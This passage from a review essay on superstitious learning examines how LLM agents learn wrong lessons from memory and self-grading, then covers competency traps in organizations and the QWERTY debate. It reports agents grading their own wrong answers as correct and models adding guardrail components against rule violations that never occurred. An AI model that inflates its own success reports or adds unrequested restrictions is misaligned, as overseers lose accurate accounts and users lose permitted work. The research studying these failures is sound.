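The experiment has other limits. In each session, the model read one lesson once and named a tool without calling it, so the results are weak evidence about agents that accumulate hundreds of lessons. Each model gave one answer per condition, all on 9 October 2026, and nobody has replicated the results. Nakayashiki is the sole author and relied on language models for most of the design, programming, analysis and drafting. Language models also reviewed the work, but no outside human has.

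Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis code before collecting the main data, so the headline result is unlikely to have come from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards.

### When the agent marks its own work

Nakayashiki's models always knew whether the previous run had succeeded. In many real tasks nobody tells the agent, so it has to grade its own work or ask another model to. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent stores these grades and relies on them later. Reward inflation here means that wrong answers enter memory with higher grades than they deserve.

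On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the larger GPT-5.4. The method of establishing the right answers differed between models, so these rates can't be used to rank them, but they do suggest that a more capable model can still grade its own answers leniently.

Asadolahi and colleagues then built an agent that turns questions into database queries and ran it on the BIRD benchmark's 1,534 questions. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes along with their grades. The grader approved 90% of the correct queries and 76% of the wrong ones. This is close to the situation in which Levitt and March expect superstitious learning, because the agent's judgement of its own success hardly depended on what it had done.

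In their model of the feedback loop, such grades can make a memory worse over time. They estimate that an agent with a clean memory gets 32% of queries wrong. Out of its first 100 queries, the grader approves about 24 of the 32 it gets wrong and 61 of the 68 it gets right, so 28% of the approved episodes are wrong. They also estimate that each additional percentage point of wrong episodes among those the agent trusts raises its error rate by 0.38 points. With 28% wrong, its error rate rises to about 43%, and 39% of the next batch of approved episodes are wrong. If the calculation continues, the share of approved episodes that are wrong settles at about 45%. In the experiment, it was 42%.

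The estimate of 0.38 comes from a correlation, so it could partly reflect hard questions resembling other hard questions. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this and found that the correlation had the same direction at each difficulty level.

Memory helped despite the inflated grades, raising the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 52.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the system downgraded suspicious episodes, in which the query had crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that was not in the question. Inflation therefore seems to have made memory less useful but not harmful. Each figure is an average of only two runs through the benchmark, in different orders.

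Luck explains little of this, since the main fault was a judge that approved wrong queries. The agent stored past queries and their grades, but no explanations of why the queries had worked. The experiment therefore shows that a faulty judge can create the conditions for superstitious learning, but not that the agent formed false beliefs about causes.

Using a stronger model as the judge did little to help. When GPT-5.4 regraded Haiku's factual answers, its mistakes tended to coincide with Haiku's own, and its grades correlated with the truth at only 0.29. Combining three GPT-5.4 models did not solve the problem either, since they were right just 21% of the time when all three agreed. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached a correlation of 0.76, and its errors were almost unrelated to Haiku's. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that a useful judge must make different mistakes from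 the agent it judges, and they prove a version of this for a simple rule that moves each stored grade towards the judge's.

### Telling bad luck from a bad method

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*, trace the same weakness to the design of the loop. If one agent acts, judges the result and writes the lesson, a misunderstanding that leads it to act wrongly is likely to distort its judgement too. In their example, an agent tries to rebook a flight and pay with a travel certificate, unaware that the airline does not accept certificates for changes to existing bookings. Each step follows sensibly from the last, so the agent may record the attempt as a success and repeat it with the next customer.

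They tested the effect of wrong lessons that an agent had retrieved from memory by running the same customer-service tasks under three conditions, with 60 runs each. With the wrong lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Without the lesson, it made the error in 30% of runs and completed the task in 55%. With a corrected lesson, it made the error in 20% of runs and completed the task in 65%.

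This is the clearest match to superstitious learning among these experiments, because an agent drew false lessons from its experience and later runs acted on them. The model's behaviour changed as if it were convinced of the lessons, though whether a model is convinced of anything is debatable. Zhu and colleagues selected the cases, so the results do not show how often lessons do this much damage. The agent also made the same errors in 30% of runs without any lesson, so the lessons partly reinforced mistakes it was already prone to make.

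Nakayashiki also attributes to them the argument that one agent's experience provides no reference distribution (the spread of results from comparable runs). Without one, the agent cannot tell a chance failure from a mistake about how its environment works.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's plans can never work, like the plan to pay with a certificate, and that the rest are sound but fail 16% of the time by chance. After one failure, there is a 41% chance that the plan can never work, so a lesson to abandon it would be wrong more often than right. The chance rises to 81% after two failures in a row and 96% after three. A few repetitions would resolve most cases, but a loop that writes its lesson after a single run does not include those repetitions.

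Repetition helps only if the agent can recognize a failure. An agent that wrongly judges that the certificate worked will record three successes. The system that Zhu and colleagues propose therefore also varies which models act and which judge. Two different models each attempt a task twice, a third compares the four attempts and drafts lessons, and a lesson enters the shared memory only if both of the first two models approve it.

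On a set of retail tasks, 80 of every 100 draft lessons were correct. Requiring both approvals removed 18 of the 20 wrong lessons, but also about 14 of the 80 correct ones.

The complete system also performed better on customer-service tasks that had not contributed to its memory. The same model completed 76.4% of them without memory, 77.9% with ReasoningBank, 81.1% with ReasoningBank's extension that compares several attempts, and 85.1% with the complete system. This fits the argument that comparing attempts helps, but the systems differ in several ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a reference distribution.

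This voting rule succeeded, while Asadolahi and colleagues' panel of judges failed. A likely reason is that the voters had attempted the task themselves and seen how the environment responded, whereas the panel had no new evidence. Zhu and colleagues still warn that different models can share errors and that voters may keep their initial misconceptions.

### Revisions that win on a few runs

Some systems test a change before keeping it, which raises the question of how many runs the test needs. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly revise the harness of another agent that operates a simulated robot arm. A harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including its prompts, tools and control rules. In each round, the revising agent studied a set of runs and proposed one change, and the system kept the change only if the robot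 then completed more of the same training tasks than before.

With five runs per test, a single lucky result raises the measured success rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose a change lowers the true success rate from 40% to 30%. If each version gets five independent runs, the worse version will still score higher about 25% of the time. With 100 runs each, it will score higher about 6% of the time. Choosing a version after only five runs is much like promoting managers who have won a handful of gambles.

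Wei and colleagues ran 30 rounds with each test size and then tried the final harnesses on new tasks. The original harness completed 51% of these tasks. The final harnesses completed 47% after tests of 5 runs, 54% after tests of 10, 51% after tests of 20 and 67% after tests of 100. The harness from the 10-run tests had reached 70% on its training tasks, so most of its apparent improvement did not carry over to new ones.

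This supports the case for larger tests, but with one series of revisions per test size and 100 runs on the new tasks, only the 67% figure is clearly higher than the original 51%. Apart from chance, small tests can also mislead because a change may score well on five or ten fixed tasks by suiting only those tasks, however often the system repeats them.

In another comparison, the system kept every proposed change, and success on the training tasks fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds. The decline suggests that bad changes accumulate when nobody screens them. Wei and colleagues instead blame changes that scored well on a lucky set of runs, but a system that keeps every change ignores the scores, so luck cannot influence which changes survive. The difference of eight runs in a hundred could also be partly chance.

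*CoTrace* (2026) reports a larger collapse in agents that work in a computer terminal. When changes were adopted without testing, the success rate fell from 26.7% to zero in five rounds. In a comparable series where changes were tested before adoption, it stayed between 23% and 29%. The fall to zero suggests that the changes broke something essential. Both experiments measure the revised agents' performance but not the revising agent's beliefs about its changes, so they are evidence about noise and poor selection, not superstitious learning.

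## Wrong causes drawn from a single episode

Even when an agent knows that a run failed and bad luck played no part, it can still blame the wrong step. A run usually has many steps but only one result, and nobody sees how it would have ended if one step had been different.

### Ten steps and one result

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to prepare a sales report, which comes out right only if every step is right. Exactly one step was wrong, and the agent learns only that the report is wrong. An error in any of the ten steps would produce the same failure, so if all ten were equally likely to be the wrong one before the run, each still has a 10% chance afterwards. If several steps may be wrong, the failure rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong steps, the one with no errors.

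The agent also has the record of the run, which may help it narrow down the cause of a failure. But if it saves a date in the wrong format at step 2, the error message may not appear until step 7, which makes step 7 look like the cause.

The agent could find the step that caused the failure by rerunning the task with corrections. If it can correct any step and nothing else changes, correcting one step at a time takes 5.4 reruns on average, and correcting half of the remaining possible steps at a time takes three or four. An agent that writes its lesson straight after the failure hasn't tried either method. If it then changes four steps at once and succeeds, it still can't tell which of the four changes mattered.

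Chance makes reruns less reliable. *HPFA* (2026), which describes a method for finding errors in model reasoning, defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement could lead to success after the model regenerates all later steps. If any rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, replacing each of the nine harmless steps once has an 87% chance of making at least one look like the cause. The definition also counts only the earlier step as the root cause when correcting either of two steps would have rescued the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the world may change between attempts, so a retry may succeed because of something the first attempt left behind.

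### How organizations study a single case

Organizations can rarely rerun an event. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two broad strategies for learning from events that happen once or hardly ever. One is to examine the event in detail and interpret it in several ways. The other is to also consider near-misses and imagined alternatives.

Close examination can rule out explanations. If the records show that the first six steps of the sales report produced the right figures, only the last four could have caused the error. Recording several interpretations keeps other explanations under consideration. After a failed product launch, the sales staff may blame the price and the engineers may blame rushed testing, and an organization that records both views still has a question to investigate. However, details and opinions about a single launch do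 not show what would have happened at a lower price.

Near-misses come closer to providing the missing comparison. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* defines a near-miss as an incident that does not reach the patient. Such incidents happen more often than harmful ones and give early warning without harming the patient, although hospitals find them harder to learn from. Suppose nurses catch 49 of every 50 wrong doses. The 49 near-misses can show where wrong doses come from, and comparing them with the one accident may reveal why the last check failed. But every near-miss is evidence both that the danger is real and that the safeguard works, so two managers can draw opposite conclusions from it.

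People explaining an accident often pick out something a person did and imagine it done differently. The remedy they propose then targets that action, and the faulty equipment or bad schedule behind it may get less attention.

March and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do not guarantee agreement or valid knowledge, and may not improve performance or even help the organization survive. A larger set of interpretations is more likely to include the right one, but it makes agreement harder, and an organization that cannot agree may be unable to act.

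A language agent's reflection is usually much poorer than this, because one model reads one run and writes one account of it. How much that matters depends on how well the model can find the error by reading the run.

### How well current models find the faulty step

Researchers test this with failure-attribution benchmarks, collections of failed runs that are each labeled with their decisive step. That step is usually the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. A widely used benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents.

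In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on Who&When and on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. They compared a single reading of the whole run with their own method, in which the model maps how each step used earlier information and traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards before choosing the step that caused the failure. In one run, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, overlooks one of the films in it at step 16, and reports a total of five instead of six at step 19. The method correctly selects step 16.

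| Model | Who&When, one reading | Who&When, one reading, within one step | Who&When, DeFA | Who&When Pro, one reading | Who&When Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 46.7% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

Accuracy depends heavily on how the models are asked to find the error. When the same models narrowed down the error by repeatedly choosing which half of the run contained it, they found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of the Who&When runs. *FALAT* (2026) reports 38.8% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 on the computer-generated part of Who&When and 18.9% on the hand-crafted part, and concludes that larger models alone do not reliably solve the problem.

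The two benchmarks give very different impressions, and both may mislead. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting controlled errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This gives good evidence that the labelled step caused the failure, but inserted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading one step at a time found the error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. In one of those systems, no reasoning appeared after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because models already score close to the maximum on them.

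Scores on Who&When may be too low, partly because people can disagree about which step to label. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found a similar gap between exact and near-miss answers on another set of runs. It suggests that some models pick the observation that reveals an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. Even so, about half of the single readings in the table missed by more than one step.

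Many failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task, and found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible.

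An agent that must say which step ruined a run has no good answer when it stopped too early. A lesson about what it left undone would be more useful. For these failures, Naagarajan and Streif by convention label the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step therefore scored 67% to 96% on their data without using the contents of the runs, but it did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

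### The right step with the wrong diagnosis

A useful lesson also requires knowing why a step went wrong, not only which step it was. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B read records of 1,821 episodes from six kinds of task and answer whether anything had gone wrong, where and why. Both models correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94% of the time, but they answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the episodes. Identifying the cause was the most common obstacle.

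Huang and colleagues then gave agents a past failure to learn from, sometimes followed by unrelated episodes, and placed them just before a point where a similar failure had occurred. For single-step errors, the agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% of other cases. But when the model had found the right step, regardless of its diagnosis, they avoided a repeat in 34.6% of cases, compared with 39.6% when it had not.

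The gap is larger than the averages show. The model found the right step in 745 cases, and in 363 of those it also had the right diagnosis. For the other 382, where the diagnosis was wrong, the avoidance rate works out at about 21%. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows where a failure happened but not why has nothing useful to act on, and may be misled.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures combine six very different tasks. An agent with no memory of past episodes, using Qwen3-32B, avoided the target failure in 15% of household tasks and 58% of web shopping tasks. If the wrong diagnoses that identified the right step came mostly from tasks where avoidance is rare, the same pattern could appear without the lessons misleading the agents. The automatic check for avoidance was also only 82% accurate when Huang and colleagues validated it.

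Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that better diagnosis helps. When they added their method's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written skills for an agent, accuracy on the test tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Neither experiment used the models most likely to diagnose well in late 2026, so agents built on stronger models may write better lessons.

### Reflections about the wrong object

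In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) argue that a Reflexion agent may keep rewriting the same false diagnosis and ignore the evidence from its retries, which should soon expose the error. They call this "memory confabulation".

They analysed published logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 AlfWorld household tasks. They measured repetition as the share of reflections after the first that scored at least 0.85 for text similarity with an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four repeat earlier ones, its repetition rate is 0.75. They call its memory frozen if the rate is at least 0.5.

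Of the 50 tasks that required at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memory. None of the 121 reflections for those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent was given the correct task again at every attempt.

A mistake about which object to fetch leads to a mistake about which action caused the failure, because the agent is then explaining why it failed at a task nobody gave it. The count of 121 probably overstates such mistakes, since a reflection such as "I should have checked the drawers first" mentions no object and may still be right.

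Tasks with frozen memory took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for tasks with more varied reflections. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen tasks may simply have been harder. Some of the relationship also results from how frozen memory is measured, because when an agent fails more often, each new reflection has more earlier ones it could match.

Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, deleting its memory before every attempt and allowing ten attempts per task. It solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, where the original agent had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It never solved the other 14, which they attribute to a lack of ability. By their account, memory demonstrably did harm in only 2 of the 16 tasks.

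Even those two cases are uncertain, because the original agent also started with an empty memory, so deleting the memory cannot explain the new agent's success at its first attempt. Two other sets of reruns make it more likely that the memory did harm. Across all three sets, GPT-3.5 solved these two tasks at the first attempt five times out of six, and an agent with such a high chance of success would be unlikely to fail six or seven times in a row unless something had lowered that chance.

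But the original runs may not be comparable with the reruns. Dixit and colleagues list between 2 and 14 original attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks, with nine or fewer for twelve of them, yet their summary counts none as solved. An agent that kept failing would have written reflections through all 15 attempts, so the agent probably solved most of these tasks with its memory in place. If so, either memory sometimes helped or the model and set-up had changed by the time of the reruns.

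Dixit and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary Reflexion method. The model named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 without memory. Naming the right object was therefore not enough for the agent to succeed.

### Whether pass/fail feedback is to blame

Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that reveals only whether a run passed or failed. Their remedy is a program that searches the log for repeated identical actions and for actions that returned "Nothing happens". The program adds these failures to the reflection prompt, so the model does not have to find them.

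With this remedy, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it solved without memory. However, the new prompt also restates the task and tells the model to name the exact objects in its plan. These changes alone could explain why the reflections named the right object, regardless of what the program found in the log.

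Dixit and colleagues compare how often frozen memory occurs in four sets of tasks. With pass/fail feedback, they count it in 32% of the AlfWorld tasks, 82% of tasks in a simulated online shop and 46% of HotPotQA questions. They count it in 17% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, where the agent sees which test its program failed.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. GPT-3.5 may simply be better at explaining a fault in a short program than at explaining a long search through a house. The HotPotQA figure is also a different measure from the others, because it is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The difference between AlfWorld and HumanEval (16 of 50 tasks and 4 of 23) could easily be chance.

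Other results from the same experiments count against a simple version of the claim. GPT-4o-mini received the same pass/fail feedback as GPT-3.5 in AlfWorld but never left out the object. In one HumanEval problem, GPT-3.5 wrote the same vague diagnosis nine times even though the feedback showed the failed test.

The remedy did not clearly help with programming either. Of the four HumanEval problems with frozen memory, the agent solved two before the change and two after it, gaining one and losing another. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections on them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 in one case and from 0.50 to 1.00 in the other.

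Pass/fail feedback leaves more explanations open, as the ten-step example shows, so it probably makes wrong diagnoses more likely. A fair test would use the same tasks, model and prompt, and vary only whether the agent is told which step failed.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

A model that expects a failure may find a cause even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the logs of a simple board game in which every move was labeled "legal". The models could add up to four components to the agent that played the game. One of these components would block violations of a "special rule" that the game did not have.

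When the logs had no noticeable pattern, the models added this component in none of 60 runs. When a few games happened to include repeated moves to the same square, the models added it in 15 of 60. Their stated reason was that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule, although the label on every move contradicted this. Wang and colleagues think the models took the rule from real board games, which sometimes restrict repetition.

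The error occurred only when three conditions were met. The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule, since three other patterns, such as moves to the corner squares, produced no errors in 180 runs. The instruction had to presuppose failures, and the prompt had to leave open whether there were unstated rules. A neutral instruction or one sentence stating that the rules were complete was enough to reduce the count to 0 of 60. Nakayashiki's single instruction, which allowed "no change needed", may have worked for a similar reason.

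The 25% average describes none of the five models well. GLM-5.1 made the error in 11 of its 12 runs, most of the total, while two models never made it. When the logs did contain an illegal move of the relevant kind, all five models added the component every time, so adding it was a reasonable response to real evidence.

Wang and colleagues also ran a loop in which models could add components over four rounds but never remove them. Even with a neutral instruction, the useless component had entered 11 of 60 systems by the fourth round. It blocked no legal moves and did not lower the score, so the score gave no reason to reject it.

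A stricter rule kept the useless component out of all 60 systems, and all 60 still acquired the two components that fixed real failures. Under this rule, the loop accepted a component only if the model cited a real failure that the component would prevent and a program confirmed this. The rule depends on an exact record of which moves were illegal. For the ten-step sales report, an agent would first have to find out which step was wrong.

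## Competency traps in organizations

The errors described so far all involve misjudging luck, success or a cause. In a competency trap, an organization can judge every result correctly and still keep an inferior procedure, because practice has made that procedure currently work better than a superior one it has hardly used.

According to Levitt and March, the trap arises because organizations learn which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones they use. A company choosing between two accounting programs, for example, will compare the results its staff get from each, but those results depend partly on which program the staff already know. Observed success therefore reflects both a procedure's potential, meaning how well it would work once mastered, and the organization's current competence in using it.

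Often this does no harm. If the procedure that an organization practises most also has the highest potential, specializing in it pays.

### A better procedure that needs practice

Suppose a repair workshop can look for faults in two ways. Procedure A finds the fault in 70% of jobs and does not improve with practice. Procedure B starts at 50% but improves by 5 percentage points with each use until it reaches 90%.

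| Use of B | Chance that B finds the fault | Faults found so far, compared with A (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | −0.20 |
| 2nd | 55% | −0.35 |
| 3rd | 60% | −0.45 |
| 4th | 65% | −0.50 |
| 5th | 70% | −0.50 |
| 6th | 75% | −0.45 |
| 7th | 80% | −0.35 |
| 8th | 85% | −0.20 |
| 9th | 90% | 0 |
| 10th | 90% | +0.20 |

B matches A on its fifth use and has made up for its early losses by the ninth. Over 100 jobs, B would find about 88 faults, compared with 70 for A.

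A workshop that always picks whichever procedure works better now will never get this benefit. It compares A's 70% with B's 50% and chooses A, so nobody practises B and the comparison is the same next time.

A short trial of B doesn't solve the problem. After four jobs, B will have found 2.3 faults on average, while A would have found 2.8. Even after nine jobs the totals are only equal, although B is much better by then. The average over a trial understates how good a procedure has become if it is still improving. The last few results are a better guide, but with so few, chance can easily distort them.

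A more impulsive workshop, one that switches procedures after every failure, would escape the trap if its staff didn't forget what they had learned. They return to B each time A fails, and so get more practice with it. Once they have mastered B, they use it for ten jobs on average before it fails, compared with about three for A. They therefore use B for 75% of jobs and find 85% of faults overall, while the careful workshop, which never acts on a single failure, stays at 70%.

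### What makes a trap more or less likely

The most obvious factor is the gap in potential, meaning the difference in what the two procedures can produce when mastered. Suppose that A produces 70 units a day and that beginners achieve five-ninths of a procedure's potential. A new procedure with a potential of 90 units starts at 50, below A, while one with a potential of 130 starts at about 72 and exceeds A on the first day. Moderate improvements are therefore easier to miss than large ones, and Levitt and March accordingly expect the status quo to be unstable when a new routine is much better than the old one.

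The order in which an organization encounters procedures also matters. If the workshop had used B five times before it heard of A, B would have reached 75% and A would have had little appeal. Later procedures are usually better as a technology develops, so organizations tend to encounter them after becoming good at an earlier one.

A trap is easier to escape when people improve faster with the new procedure. If B gained 10 points per use instead of 5, it would match A on the third use and make up for its early losses by the fifth, so a much shorter trial would reveal its value. Training on practice machines would also help, because staff could get through the worst period before any customer depended on their work.

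Practice with the old procedure has the opposite effect. If A had improved to 80% while the workshop was ignoring B, B would need 18 uses instead of nine to make up for its early losses.

Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production that suggests how large such an advantage can become. Labour costs fell steadily as factories built more airframes. The labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labour cost of the next airframe by about a fifth.

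Suppose a factory has built 1,000 airframes by one method, and a new method would need half as much labour at the same level of experience. The first airframe built by the new method would still take about 4.6 times as much labour as the next one built by the old method. Labour per airframe under the new method would not fall to the old method's level until about the 115th airframe.

Committing quickly to whichever procedure is ahead also increases the risk, as Herriott, Levinthal and March found in 1985.

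### Why exploitation crowds out exploration

The workshop's choice is an example of a broader problem, which March (1991) describes in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* as balancing exploration with exploitation. Exploration includes search, experimentation and risk-taking, while exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and carrying out what the organization already knows how to do. An organization that only explores runs many experiments but masters none of the procedures it tries, and one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre procedure.

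March argues that learning from experience tends to favour exploitation, whose returns are more certain, arrive sooner and go to the people who did the work. In the workshop, the losses from B begin with the first job and the gains only with the sixth. A manager who leaves after five jobs would find an average of 3.0 faults using B and 3.5 using A, and any benefit from learning B would go to the next manager. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, make a similar point about organizations whose decision-makers change jobs often.

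A success trap is a cycle in which an organization gets better at an activity, does it more often, and so gives up more by trying anything else. Success at lower levels can also hide the need for a larger change. For example, if a defence manufacturer loses orders at home but its sales staff find buyers abroad, its leaders are under less pressure to ask whether the company should make something else.

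Competition does not necessarily correct this. An organization that explores suffers the losses from its failures, but others can often copy its successes. Each organization may therefore do best to wait for another to experiment, but if they all wait, there will be nothing to copy.

Levinthal and March also describe the opposite problem, a failure trap, in which an organization keeps abandoning new procedures before it has learned to use them. This happens because most new ideas are bad, good ones usually perform poorly at first, and targets fall more slowly than they rise. The impulsive workshop's rule could lead to this trap, but it worked there because the staff kept returning to the same new procedure. If they tried a different one after every failure, and each started at 50% and improved as B does, only 11% of the new procedures would survive long enough to match A.

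Rapidly rising targets can break a success trap. If the workshop's owner demands that staff find 80% of faults, A counts as a failure and they have to try something else. A failure trap may end when targets fall quickly or an exceptionally good alternative appears. Raising targets could therefore free an organization from a success trap and push it into a failure trap.

Exploration can also disappear because people adopt the organization's beliefs too readily. March simulated an organization of 50 people facing 30 questions, each with two possible answers. The people begin with random beliefs, and the organization's official code begins with none. In each period, people adopt some of the code's answers, and the code moves towards the majority view of the people who have more right answers than it does. Nobody checks an answer against reality, and eventually everyone agrees, though not always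 on the right answers.

Across 80 simulations for each combination of settings, organizations generally ended up knowing more when people learned slowly from the code. They knew the most when the code also learned quickly from people. Suppose an employee is right about something the code has wrong. If she has a 90% chance of adopting the code's answer in each period, she will almost certainly have given up the right answer within two or three periods. With a 10% chance, she will still hold it after five periods 59% of the time, which gives the code longer to learn from her.

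March's simulation suggests why organizations may struggle to preserve the variety that would help them escape a competency trap. Before everyone agrees, fast learners gain the most from new knowledge, even though slow learners contribute most of it, so employees have little reason to learn slowly. The simulation does not demonstrate a competency trap itself, because it has no practice effect.

### From one firm's practice to a whole market

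Levitt and March connect competency traps to increasing returns, which occur when using something more makes it more worthwhile to use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which technologies improve as more people adopt them, and shows that chance events can lock the market into a technology that may not be the most efficient.

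Drawing balls from an urn illustrates the process. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each time someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour. The first four draws have a 40% chance of all being the same colour, compared with 12.5% for four coin tosses. In this simple version, the share of red balls can settle at any level. When increasing returns are stronger and have no limit, one colour eventually takes over almost the whole urn, but nobody can predict which.

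A popular technology may have an advantage because others use it, regardless of anyone's skill with it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as the railways they connect to. A railway might therefore keep an inferior gauge even if its staff could master a better one in a day. In a competency trap, by contrast, an organization can get stuck through its own practice, whatever others are doing.

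### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Levitt and March cite it as a case of persisting with a procedure that may be far from optimal. David (1985) had argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the typewriter industry standardized on the "wrong system".

By his account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. In 1873, the arms maker Remington acquired the right to manufacture the machine. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were introducing designs that avoided jamming. Some had keyboards with a main row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

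Early touch typists learned on Remington's layout. David identifies three reasons why this locked QWERTY in. Typists' skills had to match their machines. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each additional machine made the skill more useful to typists. Retraining a typist was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

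David's evidence that QWERTY was inferior came partly from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had helped design in the 1930s. The experiments appeared to show that Dvorak's layout saved enough time to repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments and other records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, conducted and wrote the Navy's 1944 study. He also held a patent on the layout. A 1956 US government study of 20 typists found that those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate and that the evidence did not justify switching.

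The Navy result is also hard to reconcile with David's suggestion that employers had little reason to teach typists a skill they could take to another job. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would profit from any typist who stayed for a month. Employers may not have known about the result or believed it, but a benefit that large should have led more of them to try retraining.

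Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the first machines, which jammed when typists used neighbouring typebars in quick succession. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would have required using neighbouring typebars in quick succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

Their case for QWERTY on modern keyboards is weaker. It relies partly on how often typists alternate hands on the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triples, which make up a small part of typing. They also cite a calculation of finger movements that slightly favours Dvorak's layout. The 1956 study was also small, so a modest advantage for either layout remains possible.

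Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, reported strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances influenced the development of the QWERTY keyboard. That could be true even if QWERTY is a good keyboard. A competency trap requires a superior alternative, and the evidence for one here is poor. QWERTY is therefore a doubtful example of a trap, though it usefully illustrates how lock-in could work.

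### Evidence from firms

A competency trap is hard to measure because a firm's records cannot show how well it would perform with a procedure it has never practised. Comparing the firm with others that switched provides only limited evidence, since those firms may have switched because the new procedure suited them better.

Levinthal and March give Ford as a classic example, citing 1974 research by Abernathy and Wayne. Ford became extremely efficient at making the Model T and steadily reduced its cost. Replacing it with the Model A was so difficult that Ford had to stop production for a considerable time. This shows how costly it can be to leave a well-practised procedure. It does not show how much Ford lost by waiting, or whether managers would have switched earlier if they had known the eventual cost.

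Laboratory experiments published in 2009 by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan give some reason to doubt that markets get locked in to inferior products. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post on the history of QWERTY, they found no cases of lock-in and concluded that the danger existed mainly in theorists' minds. But the experiments tested how markets settle on a product, so they are only indirect evidence about firms held back by their own staff's skills.

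Retraining experiments are closer to the right design because they compare procedures after people have practised them. A workshop could do the same by training some of its staff in B and assigning jobs at random. If the true success rates were 70% and 90%, a test with about 60 jobs per procedure would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Without the training, the results would tend to favour A.

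### Hard cases

A firm may know that another procedure has more potential and still be right not to adopt it. If the workshop will close after eight more jobs, switching to B will cause more faults than it prevents. Staying with A fits the definition of a competency trap, since A performs better only because the workshop lacks practice with B, but the word "trap" wrongly suggests that the workshop is making a mistake. The term is more useful if it applies only when the benefits of switching would outweigh all the losses over the time that the organization expects to use the new procedure.

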